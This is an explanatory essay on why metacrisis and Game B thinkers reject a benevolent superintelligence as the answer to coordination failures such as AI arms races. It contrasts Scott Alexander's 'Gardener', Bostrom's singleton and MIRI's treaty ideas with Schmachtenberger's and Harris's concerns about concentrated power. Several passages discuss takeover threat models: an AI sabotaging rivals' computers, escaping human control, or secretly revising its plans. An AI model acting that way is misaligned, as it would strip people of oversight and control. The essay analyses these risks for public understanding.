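# Why metacrisis and Game B thinkers reject a benevolent superintelligence as the answer to coordination failure

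## Multipolar traps and the two schools that want to escape them

A multipolar trap is a situation in which several competitors each do what is best for themselves and all end up worse off than if they had held back. Arms races and the overfishing of a shared sea are examples. For more than a decade, some writers on artificial intelligence have suggested escaping such traps by building a machine far more capable than any human, making sure its goals match human ones, and letting it put an end to destructive competition. The suggestion comes from the rationalist community, a network of bloggers and researchers that grew up around the website LessWrong. Another group of thinkers, who use the terms "metacrisis" and "Game B", agree with much of the rationalists' diagnosis but reject this solution.

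### Two laboratories and a promise

Suppose two AI laboratories, A and B, are each building a powerful system that neither yet knows how to make safe. Each can either restrain itself, by going slowly and testing thoroughly, or race. Each decides without knowing the other's choice. Higher numbers mean a better result for that laboratory.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
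| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing therefore gets A one point more whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although they would each have gotten 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this result a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone.

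A multipolar trap has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each gain by informing on the other. In *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, Liv Boeree treats the dilemma as the simplest version of the trap. Boeree, a former poker champion who now makes videos and podcasts about competition and catastrophic risk, sees most real cases as the same dilemma with many players, including the race to build an AI with general, human-like abilities. Google DeepMind once had the field nearly to itself. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered, and each arrival gave every laboratory another reason to spend on progress and less room to spend on safety, even if none of them had bad intentions.

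Even if laboratories A and B promise each other restraint beforehand, the payoffs in the table stay the same. If A believes B, A still gets 3 for keeping its word and 4 for breaking it. A bare promise therefore leaves A with exactly the same incentive to defect, which means to break or refuse a restraint that would benefit everyone if everyone kept it.

A penalty makes restraint the better choice for a racing laboratory, whatever the other side does, if the laboratory is certain to be caught and the fine exceeds one point. If inspectors catch only one defector in four, the fine has to exceed four points. Detection and punishment can partly substitute for each other, but the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine must exceed the gain from cheating. Greenberg and Boeree reach the same conclusion about doping at the Olympics, where good tests and heavy bans would make cheating irrational.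 Boeree adds that an athlete who gives each of thirty rivals only a five per cent chance of doping should conclude that at least one of them probably is, since the chance of that is nearly four in five. That suspicion could lead a clean athlete to start doping too.

Somebody has to levy the fine. Daniel Schmachtenberger, the best-known metacrisis thinker, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), a conversation with the podcaster Nate Hagens, that this becomes a problem between countries. A government can stop logging companies from felling its national forests because it commands more force than they do, but no such authority exists over countries. Even a government that wants to keep an agreement on AI has to wonder whether the other side is secretly defecting.

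Boeree says the dilemma has this grim solution only when the players meet once. If A and B face the same choice over and over, and each answers a defection by racing ever afterwards, a defector gains one point now and loses one in every later round. With these payoffs, defecting brings no net gain as long as a laboratory gives the next round at least half the weight it gives the present one. This requires no outside enforcer, but each side must be able to see what the other did. A laboratory that expects the first really powerful system to settle the contest doesn't have this reason for restraint, because it expects no later rounds.

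The other weak point is the payoffs themselves, since racing alone may not be worth 4. If an unsafe system is likely enough to ruin its own maker, winning the race could be worth, say, 2.5, less than the 3 that comes from mutual restraint. A would then prefer to hold back if it thought the chance of B doing the same was above two in three. The remaining problem would be trust, which inspections might solve without a fine. Schmachtenberger describes nuclear deterrence in roughly this way, as a situation where winning equals losing. He does not think the AI race has reached that point, because the people who rush ahead act on the payoff they believe in, and they tend to be the ones who expect the technology to solve everything.

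### Moloch

Rationalists and metacrisis thinkers both call all this Moloch. In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom worshippers sacrificed their children. Allen Ginsberg used the name in his poem *Howl* for the machinery of modern industrial life, and Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, took it from Ginsberg for the force that multipolar traps seem to exert. Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog, then called Slate Star Codex, was among the most widely read in the rationalist community. The term has spread far enough to puzzle outsiders, including a linguist at Language Log who wondered why a discussion of AI mentioned a Canaanite god and found the answer in a bibliography that cited Alexander.

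The laboratory example is a single decision, but Alexander's general description, which LessWrong's *Moloch* quotes as its definition, covers a long series of them, which the table leaves out. Competitors are all trying to get more of one thing. When a chance comes up "to throw some other value under the bus" to get more of it, those who take the chance prosper and those who refuse disappear. Soon the remaining competitors are in about the same position relative to each other as before, but without the value they gave up. Then the next chance comes up. For example, if one laboratory skips a month of testing, its rivals skip it too, so none of them gains ground, and next they drop outside review.

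Everyday examples may be more convincing, because readers can check them against their own lives. Scientists spend more and more time on grant applications to keep pace with other scientists doing the same, while the pool of money doesn't grow and less research gets done. Boeree's example is photo filters that improve faces. She noticed that after using one on a picture she liked, she no longer liked the original. Yet an aspiring influencer who stops using filters loses followers to those who keep using them.

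Moloch is not an actual demon, but Boeree defends the name because she thinks people find it easier to rally against a villain than against a payoff table. The risk is that people will blame Moloch for everything, and Boeree herself calls it arguably *the* source of the world's largest problems. Greenberg offers the counterexample of a serial killer who enjoys hurting people, and Boeree concedes that the idea covers bad rules, not sadism. A world without multipolar traps would therefore still contain people who want to do harm, and some of them might want to rule it.

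### The rationalists and their vocabulary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has spent more than two decades warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Alexander brought many of the same ideas to a wider public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who for years directed an Oxford institute on the future of humanity, is more an ally of the community than a member, but much of its vocabulary comes from his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

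A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. People in this debate expect it to be hard to control because that work includes strategy, persuasion and the design of further AI systems.

Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people value or intend. When rationalists discuss an aligned superintelligence as a solution to coordination failure, they assume that it is aligned and immensely capable; they don't predict that it will be aligned. Metacrisis thinkers also apply the word to institutions. Boeree calls a competition healthy when each player's rewards are aligned with the good of the whole. Schmachtenberger goes further and tells Hagens that corporations, states and markets together already amount to a superintelligence, one that runs on human brains as well as computers and serves many narrow goals, meaning goals that cover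 only some people, some measures or a short time. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because a misaligned AI might have a plan that it could revise in secret, while a market has no such plan.

The third term, singleton, is Bostrom's name for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent threats to its own position and control the main features of its territory. A superintelligent AI in charge of everything would be a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship. Bostrom's candidates also include a democratic world government and even a strong set of global norms, if backed by effective enforcement. The term doesn't specify what sort of agency is in charge or whether it treats anybody well.

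In the laboratory example, any agency that can reliably impose a fine of more than one point for racing will end the trap, whether it is a parliament, a general or a machine. Alexander's own candidate is a singleton he calls a Gardener, which optimises for human values and keeps destructive competition out. Boeree allows for something similar. When Greenberg asks her whether Moloch could exist in a one-party system, she answers that a dystopian dictatorship would probably be the end product of a Molochian process, because the most ruthless competitor would have won, but that a benevolent one-party system would technically not be Molochian.

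### The metacrisis and Game B circles

"Metacrisis" is the view that ecological, technological and political dangers share underlying causes and cannot be solved one at a time. Jonah Wilberg's *Metacrisis* traces the idea to the Club of Rome, the think tank that in 1970 wrote of a "problematique", a single large problem made of interlocking smaller ones. The word took on something like its present meaning in 2011, when David Lane and a co-author blamed the financial, energy and climate crises on the way modern societies organise innovation.

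From about 2015, different thinkers began using the term "metacrisis" in different ways. Philosophers who wanted to include psychology and culture in the analysis took it up. The theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst adopted it independently and saw liberalism as the root problem. The philosopher of education Zak Stein located the metacrisis in the failure to pass a culture on from one generation to the next. Wilberg groups these thinkers by whether they look for causes inside people, in their psychology and culture, or outside them, in economic structures and incentives, though several do both.

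Schmachtenberger focuses mainly on outside conditions such as incentives. He co-founded the Consilience Project, which publishes essays on global risk, and has worked closely with Stein. But he argues that changing the culture achieves little unless the incentives change too. A wise AI company that takes its time will lose its market to a faster one, like the laboratory in the table that gets 1 because it alone shows restraint.

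Schmachtenberger makes his fullest case for common causes in *Transcript of Episode 7* of the podcast hosted by Jim Rutt, a businessman and former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. He starts with lions and gazelles. Mutations come slowly and affect both species, so when lions get a little faster, they eat the slower gazelles, and the fast ones that survive breed faster young. Power stays roughly in balance. Technology upsets the balance because people can invent a better weapon or a bigger net far faster than their prey or neighbours can adapt. He argues that groups competing at one another's expense with ever stronger tools must eventually do more damage than a finite planet can take. He concludes that preventing any single disaster helps only briefly before the same causes produce another.

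Rutt, playing the sceptic, asks why we shouldn't take money out of politics and charge companies the full price of the harm they do. Schmachtenberger answers that this is formally impossible because strong economic interests capture the laws meant to restrain them. "Formally impossible" seems too strong. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, backed the agreement with restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out, and largely succeeded without first redesigning civilisation. This one treaty counts against the claim that piecemeal remedies achieve almost nothing, though it does not refute the claim that dangers have common causes.

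Game B is a loose movement seeking a social order that does not run on win-lose competition. Its adherents call the existing order Game A. Rutt and Jordan Hall, who co-founded the video company DivX, helped start the movement in the early 2010s. Much of its discussion is about how to live and organise in small groups, and a person can take part without holding any view on superintelligence.

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and software engineer, is closer to the technical debate about AI. Schmachtenberger credits him with the contrast between technology and evolution. Landry's own objection is that machines able to sustain themselves would over time reshape the world to suit machines, so no amount of alignment at the start could last. This objection does not depend on who holds power or what incentives they face.

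Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and became famous for criticising what social media companies do to attention. He now makes a similar complaint about AI companies, and he tends to propose laws and changes in how firms design products. Boeree comes from the philanthropic wing of the other camp and co-founded a charity that directs poker players' money to the causes it judges most effective.

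These people appear on one another's podcasts and borrow one another's terms, but they have no common programme. Harris is not committed to what Landry argues about machine evolution, and Schmachtenberger calls himself a techno-optimist, provided that something other than the present economy directs the technology.

### What they share and where they part

The overlap with the rationalists is easiest to see in *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, a conversation of about an hour and a half that Boeree and Schmachtenberger (2023) published on 30 March of that year. It begins with Moloch, moves on to the metacrisis and capitalism, and gets to AI only in its second half. According to an unsigned written summary, *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, Schmachtenberger compares the economy to a standard rationalist thought experiment in which an AI told to make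 paperclips turns the whole world into them, with capital in place of the paperclips.

Wilberg judges that Alexander's essay likely shaped Schmachtenberger's whole view of the subject, and notes that Alexander had popularised the term "multipolar trap" before Schmachtenberger adopted it. Schmachtenberger also takes the rationalists' fears seriously. He urged Hagens's listeners to hear Yudkowsky's interview on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, in which Yudkowsky surprised the hosts by saying that everyone was going to die. Schmachtenberger does not share this despair and told Hagens that he sees a possible way forward, but he thought it very important to "take that as a data point" because Yudkowsky had spent his working life on the problem.

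There is little engagement in the other direction. When Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis as a framework for AI governance*, looked for discussion of the metacrisis on LessWrong, he found only a few comments and references. One reason may be that much of the case against a benevolent superintelligence exists only in recorded talk, although Landry writes essays and a book-length text covers Schmachtenberger's views on progress. The conversation with Hagens lasts more than three hours and ends with questions still open. Rutt's programme publishes a rough transcript that neither speaker has revised. Speakers can leave premises unstated or change how they use a term between recordings, and critics have no definitive version to argue with, so they have to partly assemble the objections themselves before testing them.

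Both schools think that powerful technology in the hands of unrestrained competitors ends in disaster, and that promises will not restrain them. Rationalists who share Alexander's view conclude that something has to stand above the competitors, and that an aligned superintelligence could do it better than any human government. Schmachtenberger anticipates this argument when he imagines an "AI person" telling Hagens that a central system could keep track of all the harms that markets ignore. He replies that such a system would itself be a dystopia, with nothing to check it and a single point at which it could fail or fall into the wrong hands. He wants a third option that avoids both this dystopia and the catastrophe of the race. He and his allies also argue that companies and states caught in a race will not build a benevolent machine, and that nobody can write down a suitable goal for a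 machine that powerful. Landry argues that a machine that began on humanity's side would not stay there.

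## How an aligned superintelligence is supposed to end the traps

Alexander published *Meditations on Moloch* on 30 July 2014. The essay passes through rats, coffee plantations, Las Vegas and a good deal of Ginsberg before it reaches superintelligence, and a reader could easily take the Gardener for a flourish at the end. In fact it is the conclusion of an argument, which goes roughly like this:

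1. When competition is intense enough, competitors give up anything they value that they can trade for an advantage, because those who refuse lose to those who don't.
2. Four things have so far kept this process from running its full course: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination.
3. Technology weakens all four.
4. No community can save itself by keeping its own house in order, because competitors outside will overtake it.
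5. Human values are therefore safe for good only if a single agency that cares about them has power over everyone and no rivals of its own.
6. Machines that design better machines could put one such agency so far ahead that nobody would ever catch up.

Alexander concludes that people should try to make sure this agency is on their side.

### Why the old brakes might fail

The essay's purest example of a trap is an island where a few rats find more food than they can eat, so they have time to make art. Some generations later the island is full, and one group of rats gives up art to spend longer looking for food. As a result, slightly fewer of its young die. In the end no rat makes art, and any group that takes it up again dies out.

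Alexander compares the present to the brief period of plenty after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, before other creatures arrive to share it. Ours has lasted a while because humans reproduce slowly. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves in moments and use up any surplus almost at once.

Physical limits have also sometimes protected people from terrible treatment. A slave owner who starves his slaves or keeps them awake gets less work from them, so even an owner with no conscience has a reason to limit how badly he treats them. Stimulants and tracking devices would push that limit back, and a robot that needs neither food nor sleep would remove it.

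The least obvious brake on competition is the need to please people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia may have to outcompete other plantations to survive, but it still has to grow coffee that Americans will drink and pay wages that Ethiopians will accept. Once a machine picks coffee more cheaply, the owner no longer has to care what the pickers want. If machines can do every job better than people, most people stop mattering to the economy as workers, and soon as customers too, because they have no wages to spend. Alexander similarly worries that better propaganda would let politicians win votes without governing well.

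The remaining brake is coordination, which Alexander defines broadly as agreements plus some means of enforcing them. Schools, guilds and religions provide it, as governments do. But the people who run these bodies compete for jobs and status like everyone else. Coordination also works only while those who coordinate hold most of the force, and a superintelligence would by definition hold more than everybody else combined. Alexander grants that technology makes it easier for people to find each other and organise, so his case that this brake is failing is weaker than his case for the others.

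Neoreactionary bloggers gave him the idea of a local refuge, a well-run authoritarian state that would shut out destructive competition. He has some sympathy for it, since in theory an absolute ruler has nobody left to compete with, though he adds that the ruler could turn out to be another Stalin. His main objection is that the state couldn't isolate itself. Even if it banned dangerous research, it would still face foreign armies, diseases and firms, and would have to either join the race or spend more and more on keeping competition out.

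The argument is urgent because Alexander expects something to dominate the world eventually, whatever people do. It could be a machine with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, or a mass of copied human minds that compete until they have edited out everything human, a future that the economist Robin Hanson has described in detail. If people could decline to build such machines, the old brakes might last a long time, and nobody would need to bet everything on a benevolent one.

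### Competitors with nobody inside

The last stage of Alexander's slide, in which even consciousness disappears, comes from Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Bostrom asks whether evolution could keep producing cleverer and more complex creatures until none of them was worth caring about. He starts with uploads, people who have copied their minds into computers. An upload can hire a specialist program to do its arithmetic, another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on thinking for themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans, and they lose ground to those that outsource everything. The result could be an economy of highly capable components with no conscious beings. In a milder version, everyone stays conscious but works without a break at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

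Bostrom doubts that art and humour would survive as forms of display, as the peacock's tail has. Animals use extravagant displays because they can't easily inspect one another, but advanced agents could hire an auditor to examine their inner workings and certify their worth.

The competitors Bostrom describes can win without killing anyone. Suppose people who make time for music and friends increase their wealth by two per cent a year, and single-minded rivals increase theirs by three. If the two groups start level, after five hundred years the first owns less than one per cent of the total, even though its wealth has grown about twenty-thousandfold. Bostrom would still call that a disaster, because the rivals would have used up resources that could have supported far more good lives.

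He sees two ways to stop it. The first is to prevent such competitors from arising. Uploads could check each copy for errors, but learning, growth and new combinations of parts would still cause unexpected changes, and some people alive today would willingly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Only a society that never changed could rule out such competitors. The second is to change the incentives. A tax that took a third of the single-minded group's gains would cut its growth from three per cent to two, and both groups would keep their shares.

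A country that levied this tax alone would grow more slowly than a neighbour that didn't, so the same problem would arise between countries. A government that foresaw this might drop the tax before falling behind. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could sustain such a policy, because it has no neighbour to compete with. He also considers leaving the matter to the market, where people who value good lives could pay for them. He gives three reasons why that might fail: powerful competitors could steal from others or bend the laws, values could change over the generations, and each person would be tempted to let others pay to preserve such lives.

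Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution is headed this way. He claims only that a singleton would be the sole remedy if it were. A good reply to the growth calculation is that this kind of selection favours patience, and a patient agent can have any goal. Somebody who wants the galaxy full of music in a million years has reason to save and compete now as hard as a rival who wants only growth. But this offers little to people who want to enjoy their lives in the meantime, and it assumes that agents can pass their goals on to their successors intact, which Bostrom thinks is uncertain.

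Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, adds other problems that a single agency at the top could solve, including arms races and a race to colonise space that uses up the resources it was meant to secure. He also describes a form of superintelligent rule that is less intrusive than the word "Gardener" suggests. The machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and people would hardly notice it as they pursued their own aims, much as citizens of a liberal state do. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would share the vices of large human bureaucracies.

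### What a machine adds to enforcement

In the laboratory example, a penalty deters racing only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the one point gained. Harsher penalties can make up for poor inspection only up to a point, because penalties have a ceiling. Suppose an enforcer can at most take away everything a racer has won. If B holds back, A wins four points by racing and three by holding back, so the chance of detection must be above one in four to deter A. If B races, A wins two points by racing and one by holding back, so the chance must be above one in two.

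Deterring a racer requires punishment as well as detection. The penalty must arrive before the race is over, and the enforcer must be willing to impose it. The chance that a racer is punished is the chance of detection multiplied by the chances of meeting these two conditions. If all three chances are one in two, a racer faces the penalty only one time in eight, so the penalty must exceed eight points to outweigh a one-point gain from racing. If all three are nine in ten, a penalty of about 1.4 points is enough. A superintelligence is supposed to move human institutions from something like the first case to something better than the second.

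Detection would improve because inspection takes a lot of work, and a machine could do a nearly unlimited amount of it. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says in *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an episode of Greenberg's Clearer Thinking podcast, that companies and countries are often limited by how many capable people they can put to work. A superintelligence would lift that limit. It could compare every chip shipment with every electricity bill. Bostrom also expects better surveillance and reliable lie detection to help a singleton form.

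Speed matters because a government may need months to investigate a laboratory and years to win in court. A laboratory that expects to finish its work before the ruling can ignore the threat of a fine. A superintelligence that controlled the supply of computing power could cut the laboratory off within hours.

Human threats also lack credibility. A government may be unwilling to ruin a firm that employs its voters, and may well be unwilling to risk a war to stop a foreign firm. Bostrom speculates that advanced agents could bind themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it, by letting others scan their minds or by fixing their own motives. If an enforcer could commit itself to punishing violations in the same way, laboratories would know that punishment was certain, and the enforcer would hardly ever have to punish anyone.

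A superintelligence could also use force, since it would have the power over countries that, as Schmachtenberger points out, nobody has now. It could stop B from building a second superintelligence strong enough to refuse the fine. The table would then no longer describe B's situation, because B could no longer race.

None of these advantages requires the machine to be kind. A tyrant with the same powers could stop the race just as well. Alignment affects only which rules the machine enforces and for whose benefit, and the proposal has to assume that alignment succeeds on both.

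### Whether people are selfish enough

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, by a blogger who writes as Artir, was the most thorough reply to Alexander within about two years of the essay. Artir goes through the examples one by one and argues that most of them work only if people are completely selfish. He suggests that niceness can win if people are only 95 per cent selfish.

In one of Alexander's examples, everyone in an imaginary country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses or complains. Every citizen hates the rule, but it survives because each fears the others. Artir answers that somebody would say at a family dinner that they hate the rule. The relatives wouldn't kill one of their own, and they would find that they all agreed. The news would then spread from family to friends until the rule collapsed.

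That seems right about the shocks, but the laboratories are in a different position. Once everyone in the imaginary country has stopped, nobody gains by starting again, so people only need to learn what the others think. A laboratory whose rival has stopped still gains a point by racing, even if the two have talked frankly.

Alexander's fish farmers have the same problem as the laboratories. A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so all the profit disappears. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone installs one, each farm makes $700. An owner who then switches his off makes $999, while the others drop to $699.

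A little kindness would not be enough to end these traps. A filter saves its owner $1 and saves the other 999 farms $1 each. An owner who is 95 per cent selfish, meaning he counts a neighbour's dollar as worth five cents of his own, would value the filter at about $51. He would have to count that dollar as worth about thirty cents before he paid $300. The laboratories would need to care even more. Racing gains one laboratory a point and costs its rival two, so each would have to value its rival's points at more than half its own before it held back. Artir no doubt meant his figure loosely, but few companies care that much about a competitor, even though many people care that much about their friends.

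Artir's own solution to the lake problem is a contract that binds nobody until all thousand owners have signed. Each owner therefore chooses between $700 and nothing, and a court then fines anyone who cheats. Artir admits that he needs the court, so his solution combines agreement and enforcement, as Alexander says it must, but only on the scale of a lake. Two rival countries have no court above them that could fine either one.

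His evidence about the world as it is makes a stronger objection. The world's nuclear stockpile had shrunk by the time he wrote, and several weak countries lived undisturbed beside much stronger ones. The studies he cites found little sign that countries compete by lowering their pollution standards, though one found some sign that they do so with job protection. Firms don't always compete until one fails, either. PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com merged in 2000, after their staff had been working hundred-hour weeks to beat each other. These cases are hard to explain if competition has already consumed everything it can.

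Alexander, however, believes the brakes have mostly held and that technology will release them. Artir has much less to say about this, and sets aside copied minds and a hostile superintelligence as problems he can't yet solve. He says people are mostly safe until they arrive. Setting them aside was reasonable in a dispute about lakes and sweatshops, but Bourgon now describes superintelligence as the explicit goal of most leading AI companies, so Artir leaves out the case at issue here. He hopes for a world of many overlapping institutions and some altruism, which he thinks would be hard to achieve, but a bit easier than building a superintelligence and then making it nice.

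### One machine or many

The Gardener also depends on one machine getting far ahead of all the others. Alexander thinks several competing superintelligences arriving together would be a catastrophe.

Whether one machine gets far ahead of its rivals depends on how long its lead is compared with the time it takes to improve itself. Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead. If its system doubles in ability every week, it will have doubled 26 times before the nearest rival begins, making it about 67 million times as capable as that rival. If each doubling takes six months, it will be only twice as capable, and the ratio will stay the same if its rivals then improve at the same rate. Three rivals, each half as strong as the leader, could outmatch it by joining forces, and they would have a strong reason to do so.

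The present technology looks more like the slower case. Training runs take months in data centres that use as much power as a small city, and building new chips and power stations takes even longer. So far, each further improvement of the same size in how well a model predicts text has required multiplying the computing used. A leader would also have to take control before its rivals caught up, perhaps by sabotaging their computers, while they defended themselves with systems nearly as good. Any defence that would stop a misaligned machine from taking over this way would also stop an aligned one.

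Nate Soares, MIRI's president, makes the case for a sudden jump in a conversation with Rutt, *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. He argues that today's systems are so wasteful that much better designs must be possible. Training one takes as much electricity as a small city, while raising a human mind takes about as much as a large light bulb. A modest new idea could close most of that gap in a world already full of powerful chips, and AI systems doing enormous amounts of clumsy research might find it. Early humans, he says, had no special organ of thought that other apes lacked, but being slightly better at many things was enough to take them to the Moon. Soares doesn't rule out such a jump within a year or two, though he doesn't consider it the most likely course.

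A close race among several capable systems seems more likely than one system pulling far ahead, but the speed of self-improvement is too uncertain to rely on this. One advantage of having several AIs is that a mistake in the first need not be final, and its makers could learn from it. But having several would also bring back the problem of unequal growth, because an AI that devoted part of its effort to human welfare would fall behind one that devoted none.

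This would be less of a problem for Bostrom's singleton than for Alexander's Gardener, because an alliance of leading powers counts as a singleton if it is stable and can enforce its terms. In 2005 Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, largely because of the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. That trend gives some reason to expect a single authority one day, but no reason to expect it to be a machine or benevolent.

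### From a Gardener to a halt

Yudkowsky did more than anyone to spread the idea that people might build a superintelligence that shares their values. In his best-known proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the machine would pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Rutt remembers Yudkowsky saying in 2009 that six weeks alone in a room would be enough to solve alignment with mathematical proof.

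Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Soares explained the change of outlook to Rutt by comparing superintelligence to a genie. People argue over who should make the wish and what to wish for, and Soares said he would love to have that problem. For now, he said, the genie would understand the wish and do something else, because nobody knows how to make a mind care about a chosen goal. The Gardener was a wish of this kind, and its best-known advocate now wants the world to stop building superintelligence.

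Soares compares the AI race to five people roped together on a foggy night, somewhere near a cliff. Each step forward brings money and military power, so nobody wants to be left behind, but if one goes over they all do. He wants a treaty under which an international body would monitor specialised AI chips and limit the size of training runs, though existing models could keep running. The treaty would also ban much of the research into making AI smarter than people, including ways of training it on less hardware, because inspectors could not track a system that needed only ordinary computers.

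Bourgon gave more exact terms on Clearer Thinking. The United States and China would first agree to move their AI chips into data centres that both could monitor. Nobody could train a general system with more than a trillion trillion arithmetic operations, a limit that current models already exceed, and anyone using more than a hundredth of that would have to accept monitoring. Owners would have to register any linked group of chips equivalent to sixteen or more Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor. Rutt asked Soares about a stricter limit of eight. Soares defended it by saying that few hobbyists own more than $100,000 worth of such chips.

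The treaty is meant to make detection likely enough that racing isn't worthwhile, using human inspectors to do what the Gardener would do by itself. Detection is easier because the chip industry is so concentrated. Three companies design the chips, one Taiwanese firm makes about nine in ten of them, and a single Dutch company builds the machines that firm uses. Bourgon expects this kind of control to get harder with time. He would start with smaller agreements that are easy to check, such as a promise by both countries not to release models with dangerous hacking abilities for public download.

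Rutt agrees that the danger is real but thinks the proposal is a mistake. AI companies are in one trap because they want money, and governments are in another because economic and technical strength wins wars. Each trap reinforces the other, and he doubts that any treaty will overcome both. He would rather let a "priesthood of the power supply" disconnect any data centre doing something dangerous, and turn off the electricity if that failed. Soares thinks this is even less likely to work. He says the most important fact is that world leaders don't yet understand the game they are playing, although a few have the power to stop it. He hopes that leaders who believed in the cliff would stop seeing a lone win as worth the four points it earns in the laboratory table. A treaty would then have to give each side confidence in the other, which is much easier than forcing both to act against their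 interests.

Neither man at MIRI presents the halt as a permanent rejection of superintelligence. Bourgon says that once somebody understands how to build one that people could steer, doing so would be the greatest thing humanity could do for its future. In his view, though, the next laboratory could still cause a catastrophe unless the first successful builder used the machine to prevent others from making a dangerous one. Preventing rivals is a large part of the Gardener's job, so people at MIRI still hold the old hope, but for after the halt. Alexander's essay is still the fullest statement of that hope. Bostrom's papers supply much of its theory, although he argues for a singleton of some kind and treats a machine as only one candidate.

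## The objection from concentrated power

A machine that could cut off a reckless laboratory's computing power within hours could do the same to a newspaper, a court or an opposition party. Rationalists who hope for a Gardener value that power because it would end the race. Schmachtenberger and Harris see such concentrated power as a second way for the future to go wrong, alongside catastrophe, and Schmachtenberger thinks that efforts to avoid catastrophe push the world towards it.

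### Catastrophe or dystopia

Schmachtenberger dismisses a central AI system as a dystopia in his conversation with Hagens (more than two and a half hours in). This is one half of a dilemma. If power is divided among several groups, they stay in multipolar traps, which end in catastrophe as their tools get stronger. If one group absorbs the rest, the traps are gone, but the world has "a central point of failure, capture, and corruption" and no checks on whoever controls it.

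Measures to prevent catastrophe increase the risk of tyranny, and vice versa. If somebody kills a million people with an engineered virus, voters may accept surveillance that they would have rejected a month earlier. If the government then uses it against its critics, people will try to disperse power again, with encrypted networks and weaker police, and the next person with a virus will find it easier to hide.

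Schmachtenberger thinks AI increases the danger because it is useful for nearly everything. It can improve weapons, drugs, propaganda and the chips that run more AI, whereas owning a nuclear weapon doesn't make anybody better at bioengineering. A company that develops AI for one good purpose also makes it easier for everyone else to use it for every other purpose. A program that searches for medicines, for example, can also search for poisons. So more people become able to cause a catastrophe, and a ruler with a monopoly on AI could do far more than one with a monopoly on any earlier tool.

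In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) presents the same problem as a graph with two axes. Along the "Let It Rip" axis, AI spreads more and more freely, until every business, every developing country and every 16-year-old has the latest models. The likely result is chaos, with floods of deepfakes and fraud, attacks on power grids and water systems, and amateurs doing dangerous biology. Along the "Lock It Down" axis, a few trusted companies or a state keep the technology to themselves, and the likely result is dystopia. Harris asks his audience which state, company or chief executive they would trust with a million times more power than anyone else. He complains that people who favour either approach don't want to talk about its likely result.

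Schmachtenberger's two cases cover every possibility, since either somebody has all the power or nobody does. His claims about what happens in each case are less secure. Most governments can fine a polluter but can't do whatever they like, so competitors can escape some traps without anyone having total power. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in their book *The Narrow Corridor* that liberty survives where state and society are both strong and restrain each other. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) places countries on those two scales over time. Britain and the United States end up inside the corridor. China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, both towards a dominant state, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo ends with a weak state and a weak society. Language models were probably trained on many discussions of the book, so their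 agreement with its labels is weak evidence. Even without that evidence, it's clear that some countries have suppressed private armies for generations without becoming tyrannies.

This is harder to repeat for the whole world, because a world authority would have no neighbours. When a country slides into tyranny, its neighbours still take in its exiles and embarrass its rulers by prospering.

Harris's other prediction, that spreading AI brings chaos, depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) accepts that progress in fields where defence has the advantage could make the world more stable, and that spreading the technology could help preserve checks on power. For instance, if AI finds and repairs software flaws faster than criminals can exploit them, giving everyone access to it may be the safer policy. This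 hardly applies to engineered viruses, because making one may take weeks and vaccinating everyone takes much longer.

### If alignment succeeds

If laboratory A finishes first and its superintelligence stops every rival, the result could be a dystopia in any of three ways. The head of the laboratory, or a president who has surrounded it with soldiers, could use the machine to rule everyone else. The machine could rule in pursuit of its own aims. Or everyone involved, including the machine, could mean well but impose a terribly mistaken policy that nobody could reverse.

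Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish a state that controls superintelligence from a superintelligence that escapes human control. Either might turn the present anarchy among countries into a hierarchy with itself at the top. Harris also treats loss of control as a separate problem. In his graph, he assumes that somebody can control AI, but he says that nobody reliably can.

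Assuming that alignment succeeds rules out a machine with hostile aims. Whether it also reduces the danger of people capturing the machine depends on the definition of alignment, because an aligned AI fits what people value *or* intend, and those can be very different. If the machine does whatever its operators intend, better alignment makes capture worse, because an unreliable machine might fail a dictator at a critical moment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that cases where the technology behaves as its operators intend are also worth studying.

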